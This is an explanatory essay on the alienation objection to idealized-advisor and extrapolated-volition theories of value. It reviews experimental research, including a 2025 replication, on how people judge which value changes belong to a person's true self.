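# Folk judgments about the true self, predictions of value change, and whether people would recognize their extrapolated values

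## Extrapolated values and the question of recognition

Extrapolated values are the values a person would hold after some idealizing process, such as learning all the relevant facts and reflecting on them without error. Several theories in moral philosophy tie a person's good to these values rather than to what the person currently wants. A standard objection is that the idealized values could seem foreign to the actual person, which would make it hard to see why they should determine what is good for that person. This objection is partly a guess about human psychology, and psychologists have studied related questions, such as how people decide what belongs to someone's true self (in ordinary thought, the part that makes them who they really are) and how well people predict changes in what they care about.

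The case for extrapolating starts from the fact that people often want things by mistake. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, gives several examples. Someone wants a wrench only because they falsely believe it will do the job, and getting it doesn't help. Cathy refuses to have a cat only because she wrongly thinks she is allergic. Dave is lonely and would be much happier with a cat, but has never thought of getting one. Another person believes friends who praise the opera but doesn't want to go, because they have never heard one. These examples suggest revising the simple view that people do well when they get what they want, so that it counts the desires they would have with their false beliefs removed and the missing beliefs and experience added. But shyness and impatience can block worthwhile desires too. By the end, the desires that count belong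 to someone who knows everything, has tried everything and has a different character. Noggle thinks the theory has by then lost its main attraction, the link between a person's good and what matters to that person.

### A fully informed advisor

The philosopher Peter Railton set out an influential theory of this kind in 1986. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes the definition from *Facts and Values*: a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he could contemplate his present situation with full and vivid information, making no errors in his thinking or choice of means. Railton (2003, a reprint of *Facts and Values*) restricts the theory to non-moral goodness, which covers questions such as what kind of life is good to lead.

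The worked example comes from a companion paper, Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body and surroundings and no defects of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse and that clear fluids would help. He would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place, so they are good for Lonnie, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. An imagined counterpart like Lonnie-Plus, whose wishes for the actual person determine what is good for that person, is called an idealized advisor.

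Railton looks to what the advisor wants the actual person to want, rather than what the advisor wants for himself, because idealization changes the advisor's own needs. Lonnie might have great use for more information, but Lonnie-Plus already has all of it. Shemmer gives a clearer example, an uneducated laborer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. The counterpart's love of proofs has little to do with what makes the laborer's life go well. Asking for the counterpart's advice is meant to filter out such differences.

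### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful artificial intelligence should take its goal from the extrapolated wishes of all humankind. Suppose one person, Fred, wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is to take box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

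Here the extrapolation adds a single fact. The full proposal goes much further, to what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. The third condition covers moral change. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and gives a respectable reason, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to be free of his hatred one day. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because he thinks a Fred with less hatred would reject the desire and look back on his earlier self with horror.

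Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who is asked how to write the code for a benevolent machine, a question far outside his experience. Fred would need years of teaching, during which he would meet moral questions he does not yet know how to ask and give up many of his people's beliefs. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognize any of the people he might become. He leaves the question open but offers a rough scale for it, which he calls distance. At short distance, Fred would readily agree with his extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, his present self would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks friends should not go beyond short distance with each other, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his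 friends should accept his answer.

Railton's idealization adds knowledge, imagination and good reasoning. Yudkowsky's also changes people's character and gives them a long shared history, so it would probably produce stranger results. But Yudkowsky lets character change only in ways the person already wants, and lets people's own wishes govern how the extrapolation proceeds. How well this guards against strange results depends on whether people want to change, and in what ways.

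### The alienation objection

In its simplest form, the objection is that whatever is good for a person must engage that person in some way. The wishes of an idealized advisor may fail to engage the actual person, so they cannot define the person's good.

Railton accepts a version of the first premise and supplied its best-known wording. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* quotes the passage in which Railton calls it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that a person's good might leave that person entirely cold. But Railton requires only that the good connect with what the person would find attractive "at least if he were rational and aware". Lonnie's dislike of clear fluids is therefore not a problem for Railton, since an informed Lonnie would want them. Critics who drop the condition of being rational and aware, and require the good to engage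 people as they are, rely on a much stronger premise.

Philosophers also disagree about how close the connection must be. On one reading, a thing is good for someone only if that person values that very thing. Fanciullo thinks this is too strict, because things can be good for infants and dogs, which seem unable to value anything. Fanciullo requires only some positive feeling in connection with the thing. In the case of Ann, her job, family and religion meet neither condition. Her job is tedious and meaningless to her, her family manipulates her, and her religion only shames her. Insisting that all three are good for her anyway would be alienating on any reading.

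Only the second premise contains a factual claim, which is that actual people might not see the idealized values as their own. Shemmer supports it with a good example. A person's fully informed counterpart undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person, on learning this, could reasonably refuse.

If an idealized advisor is supposed to define a person's good, and the first premise holds, one possible person with an alien advisor is enough to refute the definition, and no survey is needed. Someone who wants to act on people's behalf by extrapolating their values also needs to know how often people would disown the result (reject the values as not their own) and after what sorts of change, which experiments can help answer. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article in which Connie Rosati developed the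 objection at length, called it "an empirical question" whether ordinary people would care what their advisor wanted, but did not pursue it. The answer matters for Railton's view too. Railton expects that people who became vividly convinced that their informed selves would not want them to have some desire would count this against acting on it, and admits that the adjustment might be "merely psychological".

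### Recognizing, endorsing and remaining the same person

Recognizing a set of values means seeing them as one's own, while endorsing them means judging that they are right or worth acting on. A person can do either without the other. A man may see his love of winning as entirely his own and think he would be better without it. Someone else may accept every argument for giving away most of their income, judge that a person who did so would be right, and still feel that such a life would not be theirs.

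Someone can remain the same person while adopting values they would once have rejected. If Fred turns cruel at sixty, he still owes his old debts and is still his sister's brother, even if at thirty he would have disowned all his new values. But people do say that such a man "isn't the same person", and psychologists who study self-continuity take this way of talking seriously. They ask how far someone would still be themselves after a change, and treat the answer as a matter of degree. A high score doesn't show that the person would call the new values their own, or think them good.

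People may recognize values as their own and still not be moved by them. Noggle, borrowing from an earlier critic, suggests that a sensible person told what an ideal observer prefers might reply, "So what?" A person could say the same about values they fully recognize. The alienation objection is strictly about whether values engage people, in the sense of moving them. Recognition is still reasonable to study, because disowning values is the most obvious way to be unmoved by them, though not the only one.

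The answer may also depend on who is judging and when. Fred today, considering a future self without hatred, judges by his current values. The later Fred, looking back in horror, judges by the very values in dispute, so his approval of the change is weaker support than it first appears. A bystander has much less at stake than either. Yudkowsky's scale uses both of Fred's viewpoints, since agreement beforehand marks short distance and obviousness in retrospect marks medium distance. The alienation objection mainly concerns the person looking ahead. Bystanders' judgments are the easiest for psychologists to collect, but they carry over to one's own case only if people judge themselves as they judge others.

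### Values, vignettes and effect sizes

Psychologists who study values mostly use the word in a fairly specific sense, as in *Basic Human Values*, where Schwartz defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He distinguishes ten basic values, which each person ranks. Values are more abstract than norms and attitudes, which concern particular actions or objects. Agreeing that gay people should be free to live as they wish, for example, is an attitude. When the European Social Survey asked more than 35,000 people in 2002 and 2003 whether they agreed with this, those who gave more weight to tradition and conformity agreed less, and those who gave more weight to universalism and hedonism agreed more.

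| Value | Central goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
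| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

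In Schwartz's theory of basic values, self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence, and openness to change conflicts with conservation. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. The theory holds that people in all cultures recognize the same ten basic values, so a change of values on this measure is a change in how a person ranks them. This limits what such data can show about extrapolation, because the measure would capture a move from security toward universalism but not a distant future self's intense concern for something with no present counterpart.

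Much of the evidence on recognition comes from vignette studies, in which participants read a short story about a person and answer questions about it. Researchers write two or more versions that differ in one detail and assign participants to them at random, so any difference between the groups' answers beyond what chance would produce must come from that detail. Suppose a hundred people read about Maria, who used to prize security and now prizes adventure. Fifty read that she changed after years of reading and argument, and the other fifty read that she changed after a course of medication. Everyone then rates how far Maria is still herself, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The method is good at isolating causes, but participants are judging a stranger they know only from a few sentences.

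Suppose the average rating is 5.0 in the reading group and 4.2 in the medication group, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of 1.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages divided by that spread, which here is 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. By the rule of thumb in a University of North Dakota handout, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69 percent of the reading group rate Maria above the medication group's average, so the two groups' ratings overlap heavily.

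Partial eta squared describes the same kind of result as a proportion. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, explains it as the share of variability associated with an effect. The formula is

partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error)),

where SS stands for a sum of squared differences. The overall average in Maria's case is 4.6, and each group's average lies 0.4 away from it, so the effect contributes 100 × 0.4² = 16. The scatter of individuals around their own group's average contributes about 251. Partial eta squared is then 16 / 267, or 0.06, which again counts as medium; 0.01 is small and 0.14 large. A figure of 0.06 can look negligible beside a *d* of 0.5, though both come from the same hundred answers. The word "partial" matters when a study varies several details at once, because the formula leaves out the variation that the other details explain.

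Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, regards effect sizes as the most important outcome of an empirical study, partly because they allow comparison across studies. The comparison needs care when the same participants rate every version of a story, since some ways of calculating *d* then account for how closely each person's answers agree and others don't. An effect size also measures the difference between ratings rather than their level, which is often what we want to know when asking about recognition. For example, both of Maria's groups are above the midpoint of 4, so both lean toward thinking that she is still herself.

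### Evidence that bears on the factual claim

Experimenters cannot produce an ideally informed version of a participant, so the evidence on whether people would recognize their extrapolated values as their own is indirect. Vignette experiments on the true self are evidence about which new values people might see as a discovery about someone and which as a replacement. Ratings of self-continuity after imagined changes are evidence about whether someone remains the same person, and less directly about recognition. Surveys of which traits people would like to change in themselves concern which changes they endorse in advance, and they test the assumption in Yudkowsky's proposal that people wish to be morally different from how they are.

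Comparing the change people predict in their own values with the change researchers later measure also tests how well people foresee their future values. If they foresee them badly, a confident "I would never think that" is poor evidence of what they would disown. People who have already changed their minds can report how the old and new views look in hindsight, and they are the nearest thing to Fred looking back. But their changes have mixed causes. Schwartz notes that people tend to give more importance to values their circumstances let them pursue and less to values their circumstances block, so a new job can reorder someone's values without any new insight. Studies that give participants facts or arguments and record their views before and afterwards come closer to extrapolation proper, though only in small amounts and at the short end of Yudkowsky's scale.

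## How people decide which traits belong to the true self

Mark Pierpont was an evangelical preacher who encouraged gay people to seek a "cure" for their sexual orientation. He was gay himself and constantly fought desires he believed were sinful. The philosopher Joshua Knobe opened a 2011 newspaper essay with his case, and the Uehiro Centre's blog post about the essay, *What is my “true self”?*, has a useful discussion of it.

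People often advise someone like Pierpont to be true to himself, but that doesn't help unless he knows which side of him is his true self. One answer is his desires, which he hadn't chosen and which persisted even though he condemned them. On this view, being true to himself would mean accepting that he was gay and giving up his church's teaching about it. Knobe reports that this is the more popular answer among the general public. Most philosophers have held instead that people's deepest commitments make them who they are. Pierpont's commitments were Christian, so on their view he was true to himself when he resisted his desires.

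Where ordinary people locate the true self affects whether they would accept extrapolated values as a person's own. Railton's idealized advisor and Yudkowsky's extrapolated Fred both arrive at their wishes by knowing more and thinking better. People might readily accept such wishes as the person's own if they located the true self in reflection, but if they located it in impulse, they would suspect almost any wish that took long reflection to reach. Knobe doubted that people judge in either way. He suggested that they judge what sort of life is worth living, and then count as the true self whichever part of the person draws them towards that life.

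### Changes for better and for worse

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested the idea in three studies. In Study 1, 130 people each read 12 short stories online. Every story asked them to imagine a man who differed from them in almost every way, including his occupation and preferences, and whose behavior had changed. Eight stories were about moral matters, such as alcoholism, honesty in business, the treatment of ethnic minorities, support for terrorism, or how the man behaved as a father or a police officer. Each moral story had two versions, with the change running in opposite directions, and every participant read four changes for the better and four for the worse. The other four stories were about neutral changes, such as switching between a Mac and a PC or between cats and dogs.

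After each story, participants chose whether the man's true self, his surface self, or neither had caused the change. The study described the true self as the deepest, most essential aspect of his being, and the surface self as the things he had learned from society or others. Participants also rated on a nine-point scale how true the man now was to the deepest aspects of his being. On both measures, they connected good changes with the true self more than bad ones. The effects were very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.39 for the forced choice and 0.33 for the rating.

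In Study 1 the researchers decided which changes were good, and nearly everybody would agree with them about terrorism. So the result could mean that people see the true self in whatever their society approves of, or in whatever they approve of personally. In Study 2, Newman and his coauthors used changes on which Americans disagree. They asked 201 people whether they were liberal or conservative, and showed them eight changes. Four were in a conservative direction (from homosexuality to heterosexuality, from atheism to religion, from promiscuity to monogamy, and from being unpatriotic to being patriotic). Four were in a liberal direction (from denying global warming to supporting the environment, from sexism to egalitarianism, from greed to generosity, and from vandalizing abortion clinics to leaving them alone). Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement that something deep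 within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life, and that this true self had now emerged.

Liberals agreed more when the change was liberal, and conservatives agreed more when it was conservative. This interaction between the direction of the change and the participant's politics was weak (partial eta squared = 0.04). The gap between liberal and conservative items was *d* = 0.19 in one political group and *d* = 0.31 in the other.

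### A belief at odds with a desire

Study 3 was the closest to Pierpont's case. Knobe described its two stories in a 2013 talk, *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*. In one, Mark is a secular humanist who travels the world teaching that there is nothing wrong with being gay, and coaches people in overcoming their prejudice. But he feels disgust towards gay people himself, which he openly admits and treats as a personal struggle. In the other, Mark is an evangelical Christian who preaches that homosexuality is a sin and coaches people in resisting it, but he is gay himself and openly admits it. Each participant read one of the stories and said whether Mark's belief was part of his true self.

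People's answers depended on their politics. An overwhelming majority of liberals placed the humanist's tolerant belief in his true self, while conservatives tended to say that his disgust came from the core of him and that he had picked up the belief from a politically correct culture. With Mark, the evangelical, liberals tended to see the desire as the real Mark and the Christian belief as something laid over it, while conservatives thought that the belief was the real Mark and that he had acquired the desire from other people or from society. If people identified the true self with reflection, they would have placed both men's beliefs in it, and if they identified it with impulse, they would have placed neither belief there.

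When the philosopher Joshua Greene asked about cases in which neither side is morally better, Knobe replied that the data showed two effects. People favored whichever part of Mark they thought was good, but they also had a general tendency to favor emotion over reflection. Knobe argued that reflection still often seems like the true self because, when feelings and considered judgment conflict, observers usually think the considered judgment is better. This is mildly discouraging for anyone hoping that people will recognize extrapolated values as their own, since careful thought seems to make a value look more like part of the true self only when the observer also likes the result.

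Something similar happens when people say what a person values. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, used two stories from an earlier experiment by Knobe and Roedder. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, he believes in advancing his own race at the expense of others but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. In both, he wishes the pull would go away. Participants tended to say that the racist Jim valued equality but that the tolerant Jim did not value discrimination. Philosophers usually hold that a person values only what they approve of on reflection, and on that view neither pull should count as a value.

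The case of the racist Jim makes it harder to use bystanders' judgments to predict whether people would recognize their extrapolated values. Bystanders say Jim values equality, and would probably say the same of a later Jim who had given up his racism, but Jim himself would deny valuing equality if asked today. Unlike Yudkowsky's Fred, who wants to be rid of his hatred, Jim wants to keep his racism.

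People don't always count impulses as part of the true self either. In an experiment by David Pizarro that Knobe describes, one person flies into a rage and smashes another driver's car windows, and another, overcome with compassion, gives her jacket to a homeless man. Participants blamed the first person less than someone who did the same thing after cool reflection, but they praised the second just as much as someone who had thought it over. Judgments about the true self accounted for the difference. Participants tended to see the rage as interfering with the real person and the compassion as expressing who she really was.

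### The 2025 replication

The original studies had small samples and some of the effects were suspiciously large, so they were worth repeating. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated Studies 1 and 2 with 803 participants in the United States. They left out Study 3, partly because religion is a sensitive subject there and attitudes to it are changing fast. Their paper is a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the hypotheses, methods and analyses in advance. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our “true selves”*, rated it level 6 for bias control on the journal platform's scale because none of the data existed until after that approval.

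The 803 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All had completed at least 5,000 tasks there, so they were practiced at answering surveys. Lee and Feldman explain in *Reply to decision letter reviews* that they excluded no one and asked about political views last, so that the question could not influence the other answers. Participants could call themselves independent or "other" as well as liberal or conservative. The researchers ran both studies in one session in random order and removed names, gender and ethnicity from the stories (the "deadbeat father" became a parent).

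All the main findings held up. The bracketed ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show roughly how far the true figure could lie from the estimate.

| Effect | Original partial η² | Replication partial η² |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad and neutral changes, forced choice | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Good, bad and neutral changes, rating scale | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
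| Judge's politics by direction of change | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The effects in Study 1 shrank, as Lee and Feldman had expected, but they are still large by the usual rule of thumb. The size of the gap between good and bad changes alone is less certain. Lee and Feldman report a *d* of 0.62 for the forced choice and 1.24 for the rating, both above the original figures of 0.53 and 0.56. But the method used in the example of Maria gives about 0.44 and 0.93, the kind of discrepancy Lakens warned about. Overall, the effect seems to be medium for the choice and large for the rating.

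The political effect grew from almost nothing to a very large one. On the nine-point scale, liberals gave liberal changes an average of 6.11 and conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives gave conservative changes 6.63 and liberal changes 5.57. The 160 independents rated the two about equally, at 5.75 for liberal changes and 5.64 for conservative ones. The original researchers had made everyone pick a side, but the new answer options can account for little of the growth. When Lee and Feldman used a seven-point scale of political orientation, which kept all 803 people in the analysis, partial eta squared was still 0.34. American politics may have become more divided between the studies, or the new rating scale may have worked better than the old slider, but neither study can settle this.

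Most of the disagreement was about the conservative items. Their average ratings fell from 7.03 among people who called themselves extremely conservative to 4.34 among the extremely liberal, while the averages for the liberal items were 5.54 and 6.22. One likely reason is that conservatives also approve of generosity and disapprove of vandalism, so they had less to object to in the liberal changes. Lee and Feldman can't confirm this, because in Study 2 they asked participants whether each change was liberal or conservative, not whether it was good. Participants' politics are a stand-in for their values, probably a good one for homosexuality and a poor one for greed.

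### One story from reading to score

In the story about alcoholism, for example, participants read about someone who differs from them in almost every way and whose relationship with alcohol has changed. The change was for the better for 408 participants and for the worse for the other 395. Each participant then chose between the true self, the surface self and neither.

Of those who read about the improvement, 267 chose the true self, 133 the surface self and 8 neither. Of those who read about the decline, 139 chose the true self, 238 the surface self and 18 neither. So 65 percent attributed the improvement to the true self, and 35 percent attributed the decline to it. If each choice of the true self counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the averages are 0.65 and 0.35, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard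 deviation, 0.30 / 0.48, or about 0.63.

On average, participants traced 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self (about 68 percent) and 2.14 of the four bad ones (about 54 percent). One objection, raised in the Uehiro Centre's post, is that if people find the true self by looking for what they value, nobody could count as a racist or an opportunist deep down, which seems wrong. People do lean towards seeing the good as the real person, but they can apparently see bad traits as part of the true self too, since participants traced slightly more than half of the bad changes to it.

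Not every story followed the pattern. When a boss changed for the better, 180 of 408 participants (44 percent) traced the change to the true self, compared with 233 of 395 (59 percent) when the boss changed for the worse. The story about a romantic partner showed no reliable difference. Lee and Feldman mention only the partner as an exception, but their counts for the boss clearly show the reverse of the pattern. On the nine-point rating, participants traced good changes to the true self more strongly than bad ones in all eight stories, though the gap was smallest for the boss.

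The boss story matters because participants clearly saw its changes as morally good or bad. On a scale from −100 (very bad) to 100 (very good), they rated the boss's improvement 76 and the boss's decline −74, which is typical of the eight stories. They felt less strongly about alcoholism, at 67 and −51, but that story produced one of the largest gaps. Moral approval therefore can't be the only influence. Perhaps people suspect that a boss who becomes pleasant is doing what the job requires, and perhaps they see addiction as something that takes a person over. Both guesses involve the reasons for a change, which the stories don't give.

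### Surface self, social norms and direct questions

In the forced choice, participants had to pick either the true self or the surface self. Lee and Feldman also had them rate separately how much each change reflected the true self and the surface self. The table shows the average ratings beside the averages for the two original measures.

| Measure | Good change | Bad change | Neutral change |
|---|---|---|---|
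| Choices of the true self, out of 4 | 2.72 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| Person is now true to their deepest self, nine-point scale | 6.81 | 5.23 | 5.74 |
| Change reflects the true self, 0 to 100 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
| Change reflects the surface self, 0 to 100 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

People attributed bad changes to the true self less than good ones, but they attributed both to the surface self equally. They found neutral changes, such as switching from a Mac to a PC, the most superficial. So when a participant in the forced choice attributes a bad change to the surface self, this may mean only that the true self seemed a worse fit.

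Neutral changes scored higher than bad ones on the nine-point rating but lower on both measures of what the change came from. I think the most likely reason is that the questions differ. Turning cruel may reveal more about a person than buying a different computer does, so people trace it to something deep, but they still feel that someone who has turned cruel has gone against who they really are.

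Lee and Feldman also asked participants how well each change fitted social norms. In the nine-point ratings, people who thought a change fitted norms were slightly more inclined to see the true self in it. The correlations were 0.15 for good changes, 0.09 for bad ones, 0.21 for liberal ones and 0.16 for conservative ones, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. For the forced choice, the correlation was close to zero. These figures can't show which judgment influenced the other, but they count weakly against the idea that the true self shows when people defy others' expectations, since changes that broke with norms should then have scored higher. Norms were much more closely related to moral judgments, with most correlations in Study 1 between 0.40 and 0.70.

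Finally, participants rated from 0 to 100 how morally good and how morally bad their own true self was, then did the same for the average person's. They gave their own true self 82.8 for good and 15.0 for bad, and the average person's 71.8 and 27.2. These ratings were only weakly correlated with their answers about the stories (mostly between 0.08 and 0.28).

People judged themselves only in the direct questions. Their answers suggest that the tendency to see the true self as good is, if anything, stronger for one's own true self. This could help people recognize their extrapolated values, because someone who believes they are good deep down may be willing to see a moral improvement as their own. But they would have to see the change as an improvement now, and nobody in the study had to consider a specific change in their own values.

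### What the answers measure

In *Reply to decision letter #174*, the published exchange over the replication plan, the reviewer Andrew Christy objected that the surface-self option treats everything a person learns as outside the true self by definition. Lee and Feldman kept the wording to stay close to the original, and later listed it as a limitation. The wording is a problem for studying extrapolated values because extrapolation works largely through learning. A participant who thought that the hunter-gatherer Fred learned his later values from his teachers, but that they were still deeply his, would find no option that fitted.

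Christy also found the statement in Study 2 convoluted. It claims both that something deep within the person had always been calling them to the new way of life and that this true self has now emerged. A participant could believe that someone had become more fully themselves without believing that the new values had been there all along. Christy suggested asking instead whether the change had moved the person closer to their true self or farther from it. That question would suit extrapolation better, since a person may grow into an extrapolated value without any earlier trace of it.

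Some participants complained that the changes were abrupt and that they knew nothing about the motives behind them. Another reviewer, Sergio Barbosa, made much the same point. The idealizing theories specify a cause of change, such as new information or better reasoning, but these stories describe only the person's values before and after the change. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which new values observers will attribute to someone's true self, but weak evidence about whether observers are more likely to do so when the person reached those values by learning the facts. Study 3 comes closest to separating a value's source from its content, by contrasting a considered belief with a feeling, and the content mattered a great deal in that study.

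Study 3 has its own limitation because the question concerned only Mark's belief. When Knobe tried it on an audience, one listener asked what to answer if both the belief and the desire belonged to the true self, and Knobe told him to say yes. Someone who thinks that Mark's desire is equally part of him can therefore also answer "yes". The Uehiro Centre's post takes this view of Pierpont. It argues that his identity was simply in conflict, just as a shy person who longs for company is really both shy and sociable.

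The participants were also judging strangers, and the instructions stressed how different those strangers were from them. Pierpont approved of his convictions and condemned his desires. If he had judged himself as these participants judged Mark, he would have called the convictions his true self, while a liberal reading about him would have chosen the desires. Both would have been following the same rule, so a bystander's confidence that a change has revealed the real person is poor evidence that the person would agree.

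## Why people judge the true self to be good

When participants read about strangers who had changed, they tended to identify the stranger's true self with whatever they themselves thought was good. Whether they would judge their own extrapolated values as favorably depends partly on why they do this. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman (*The True Self*, 2017) divide the possible explanations into motivational and cognitive ones.

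According to a motivational explanation, people believe that true selves are good because they benefit from the belief. They may want to think well of themselves, but that would give them little reason to believe that strangers' true selves are good too. Or they may be optimistic about people in general, perhaps because it makes them happier or helps them trust others. In that case, people with a low opinion of humanity shouldn't share the belief.

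On a cognitive explanation, people believe the true self is good because of how they think about things in general, whether or not they want it to be true. The leading candidate is psychological essentialism, the tendency to think that things have a hidden nature that makes them what they are. On this account, a person's true self is their essence. If this is right, people should also find good essences in things they have no wish to see as good, and their opinion of humanity should have little effect on whether they judge the true self to be good.

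### Flattering oneself

In an online discussion of the 2017 review, Ophelia Deroy suggested that belief in a good true self resembles people's ordinary overconfidence about their own abilities. Gloria Origgi suggested that the belief protects people's reputations. *Nina Strohminger's response* argues that neither idea explains why people also see other people's true selves as good.

The review also claims that people judge their own true selves and other people's in the same way. This would be surprising, since people rate themselves above others on almost everything else. *My True Self is Better Than Yours* (Zhang and Alicke, 2020) reports five studies in which people favored their own true selves over other people's. Lee and Feldman's direct ratings show the same pattern, so the review is probably wrong about this.

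Those ratings also give a rough idea of how much self-flattery can explain. People rated their own true self 68 points higher for goodness than for badness, and the average person's 45 points higher, so about two thirds of the gap remains when people aren't judging themselves. Guenther and colleagues (2023) hold that the authentic self "is largely the self-enhancing self". That may describe how people think about themselves, but it can't explain why they also rate the average person's true self as good.

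Strohminger and colleagues also mention that people tend to think their experiences best reflect their own true selves, while general dispositions best reflect other people's. So if someone has never felt drawn to an extrapolated value, they may find it harder to accept as their own than an observer would expect.

### Misanthropes

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues tested whether the belief depends on optimism about people. They recruited 280 Americans online and excluded 18 who failed an attention check. Each participant read six stories of moral change, either all for the better or all for the worse. Some rated on a nine-point scale how true the person now was to the deepest aspects of his being, and others rated how likely he was to go back to his old ways. Everyone also answered a questionnaire on misanthropy, which asked, for example, whether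 others will take advantage of people who aren't careful.

The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected a reformed character to relapse. But misanthropy made no detectable difference to their ratings of the true self. Even the 39 people who scored above 5 out of 7 for misanthropy gave good changes an average true-self rating of 5.92, compared with 4.10 for bad changes.

A second study, with another 280 recruits, avoided the phrase "true self." Participants read about a robber or a professional assassin who is torn between giving up crime and carrying on. In one version, John the assassin concludes that he should quit, but the money tempts him and he kills someone the next day. In the other, he concludes that he should carry on, but his feeling that killing is wrong sways him and he looks for a peaceful job. John acts against his own judgment in both versions, but people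 usually see weakness of will mainly when he gives in to the money. Earlier work attributed this to people seeing his better side as part of his true self. The 29 most misanthropic participants showed the usual pattern very strongly, with average ratings on a seven-point scale of 6.31 when he gave in to the money and 2.46 when he looked for a peaceful job.

Only about half of each sample answered the relevant question, so the research could have missed a modest effect of misanthropy. But a gap of almost four points is hard to reconcile with a belief that people are fundamentally bad. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that misanthropes think people remain good inside but expect the world to lead them astray.

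### Participants in four countries

Americans tend to describe themselves by their private qualities, while people in many other cultures give more weight to their relationships. De Freitas and colleagues therefore repeated the original experiment in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia, with translated stories and local names. Participants first completed twenty sentences beginning "I am". Coders who did not know the hypothesis sorted these into statements about relationships and statements about the individual. The interdependence score in the table is the difference between the two shares.

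| Country | Participants after exclusions | Interdependence score | Good changes traced to the true self, out of 4 | Effect of the kind of change, partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 119 | −0.06 | 2.51 | 0.38 |
| Colombia | 204 | 0.16 | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Singapore | 102 | 0.15 | 1.77 | 0.27 |
| Russia | 126 | 0.41 | 2.15 | 0.29 |

In all four countries, participants attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad or neutral ones, and the gap between good and bad changes did not differ reliably between countries. But Americans attributed 63 percent of the good changes to the true self, while Colombians and Singaporeans attributed fewer than half. People outside the United States may be less inclined to explain any kind of change by the true self.

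The anthropologist Radu Umbres objected in the online discussion that college-educated people may differ from rural populations, and all the participants outside the United States came from universities. Strohminger accepted this but pointed out that psychologists have found cultural differences in other ideas about the self by comparing students. Strohminger claims that the belief is robust across several cultures, not that it is universal. The attention check also removed 68 of the 170 Singaporeans, so the result there comes from the more careful 60 percent of an already select group.

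### Children and adolescents

Children tend to think in terms of essences from an early age, so if essentialism explains the belief that the true self is good, that belief should probably appear early too. The evidence is mixed. In *Who am I?*, Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) asked 62 children aged 8 to 10 how much someone would change if a belief, memory or preference changed. Like adults, the children thought that changing a widely shared moral belief, such as whether hitting is wrong, would change a person more than changing a controversial one, such as whether it is wrong to tell a lie to be kind.

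In their next experiment, the researchers asked adults and children how much a person had changed after a pill made the person's moral beliefs better or worse. For example, someone who had thought stealing was wrong now thought it was okay, or the reverse. On a five-point scale, the 170 adults rated the change slightly higher when the belief got worse (3.57) than when it got better (3.42). The children's averages went the other way, at 3.46 for worse and 3.63 for better, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The researchers ran out of time at the museum after testing only 27 children, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions.

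A larger study did find a difference between good and bad moral changes. In *My Friend's True Self*, Jirout Košová, Kopecký and colleagues interviewed 217 Czech children aged 6 to 15, who imagined that a friend or someone else had changed in a science-fiction chamber. The children rated how much each change affected the core of who the person was. Bad moral changes, such as becoming cruel, were rated 1.08 standard deviations above the child's own average, while good ones, such as becoming nicer, were rated 0.07 below it. Morality also became more important relative to other traits as children got older, especially around age nine.

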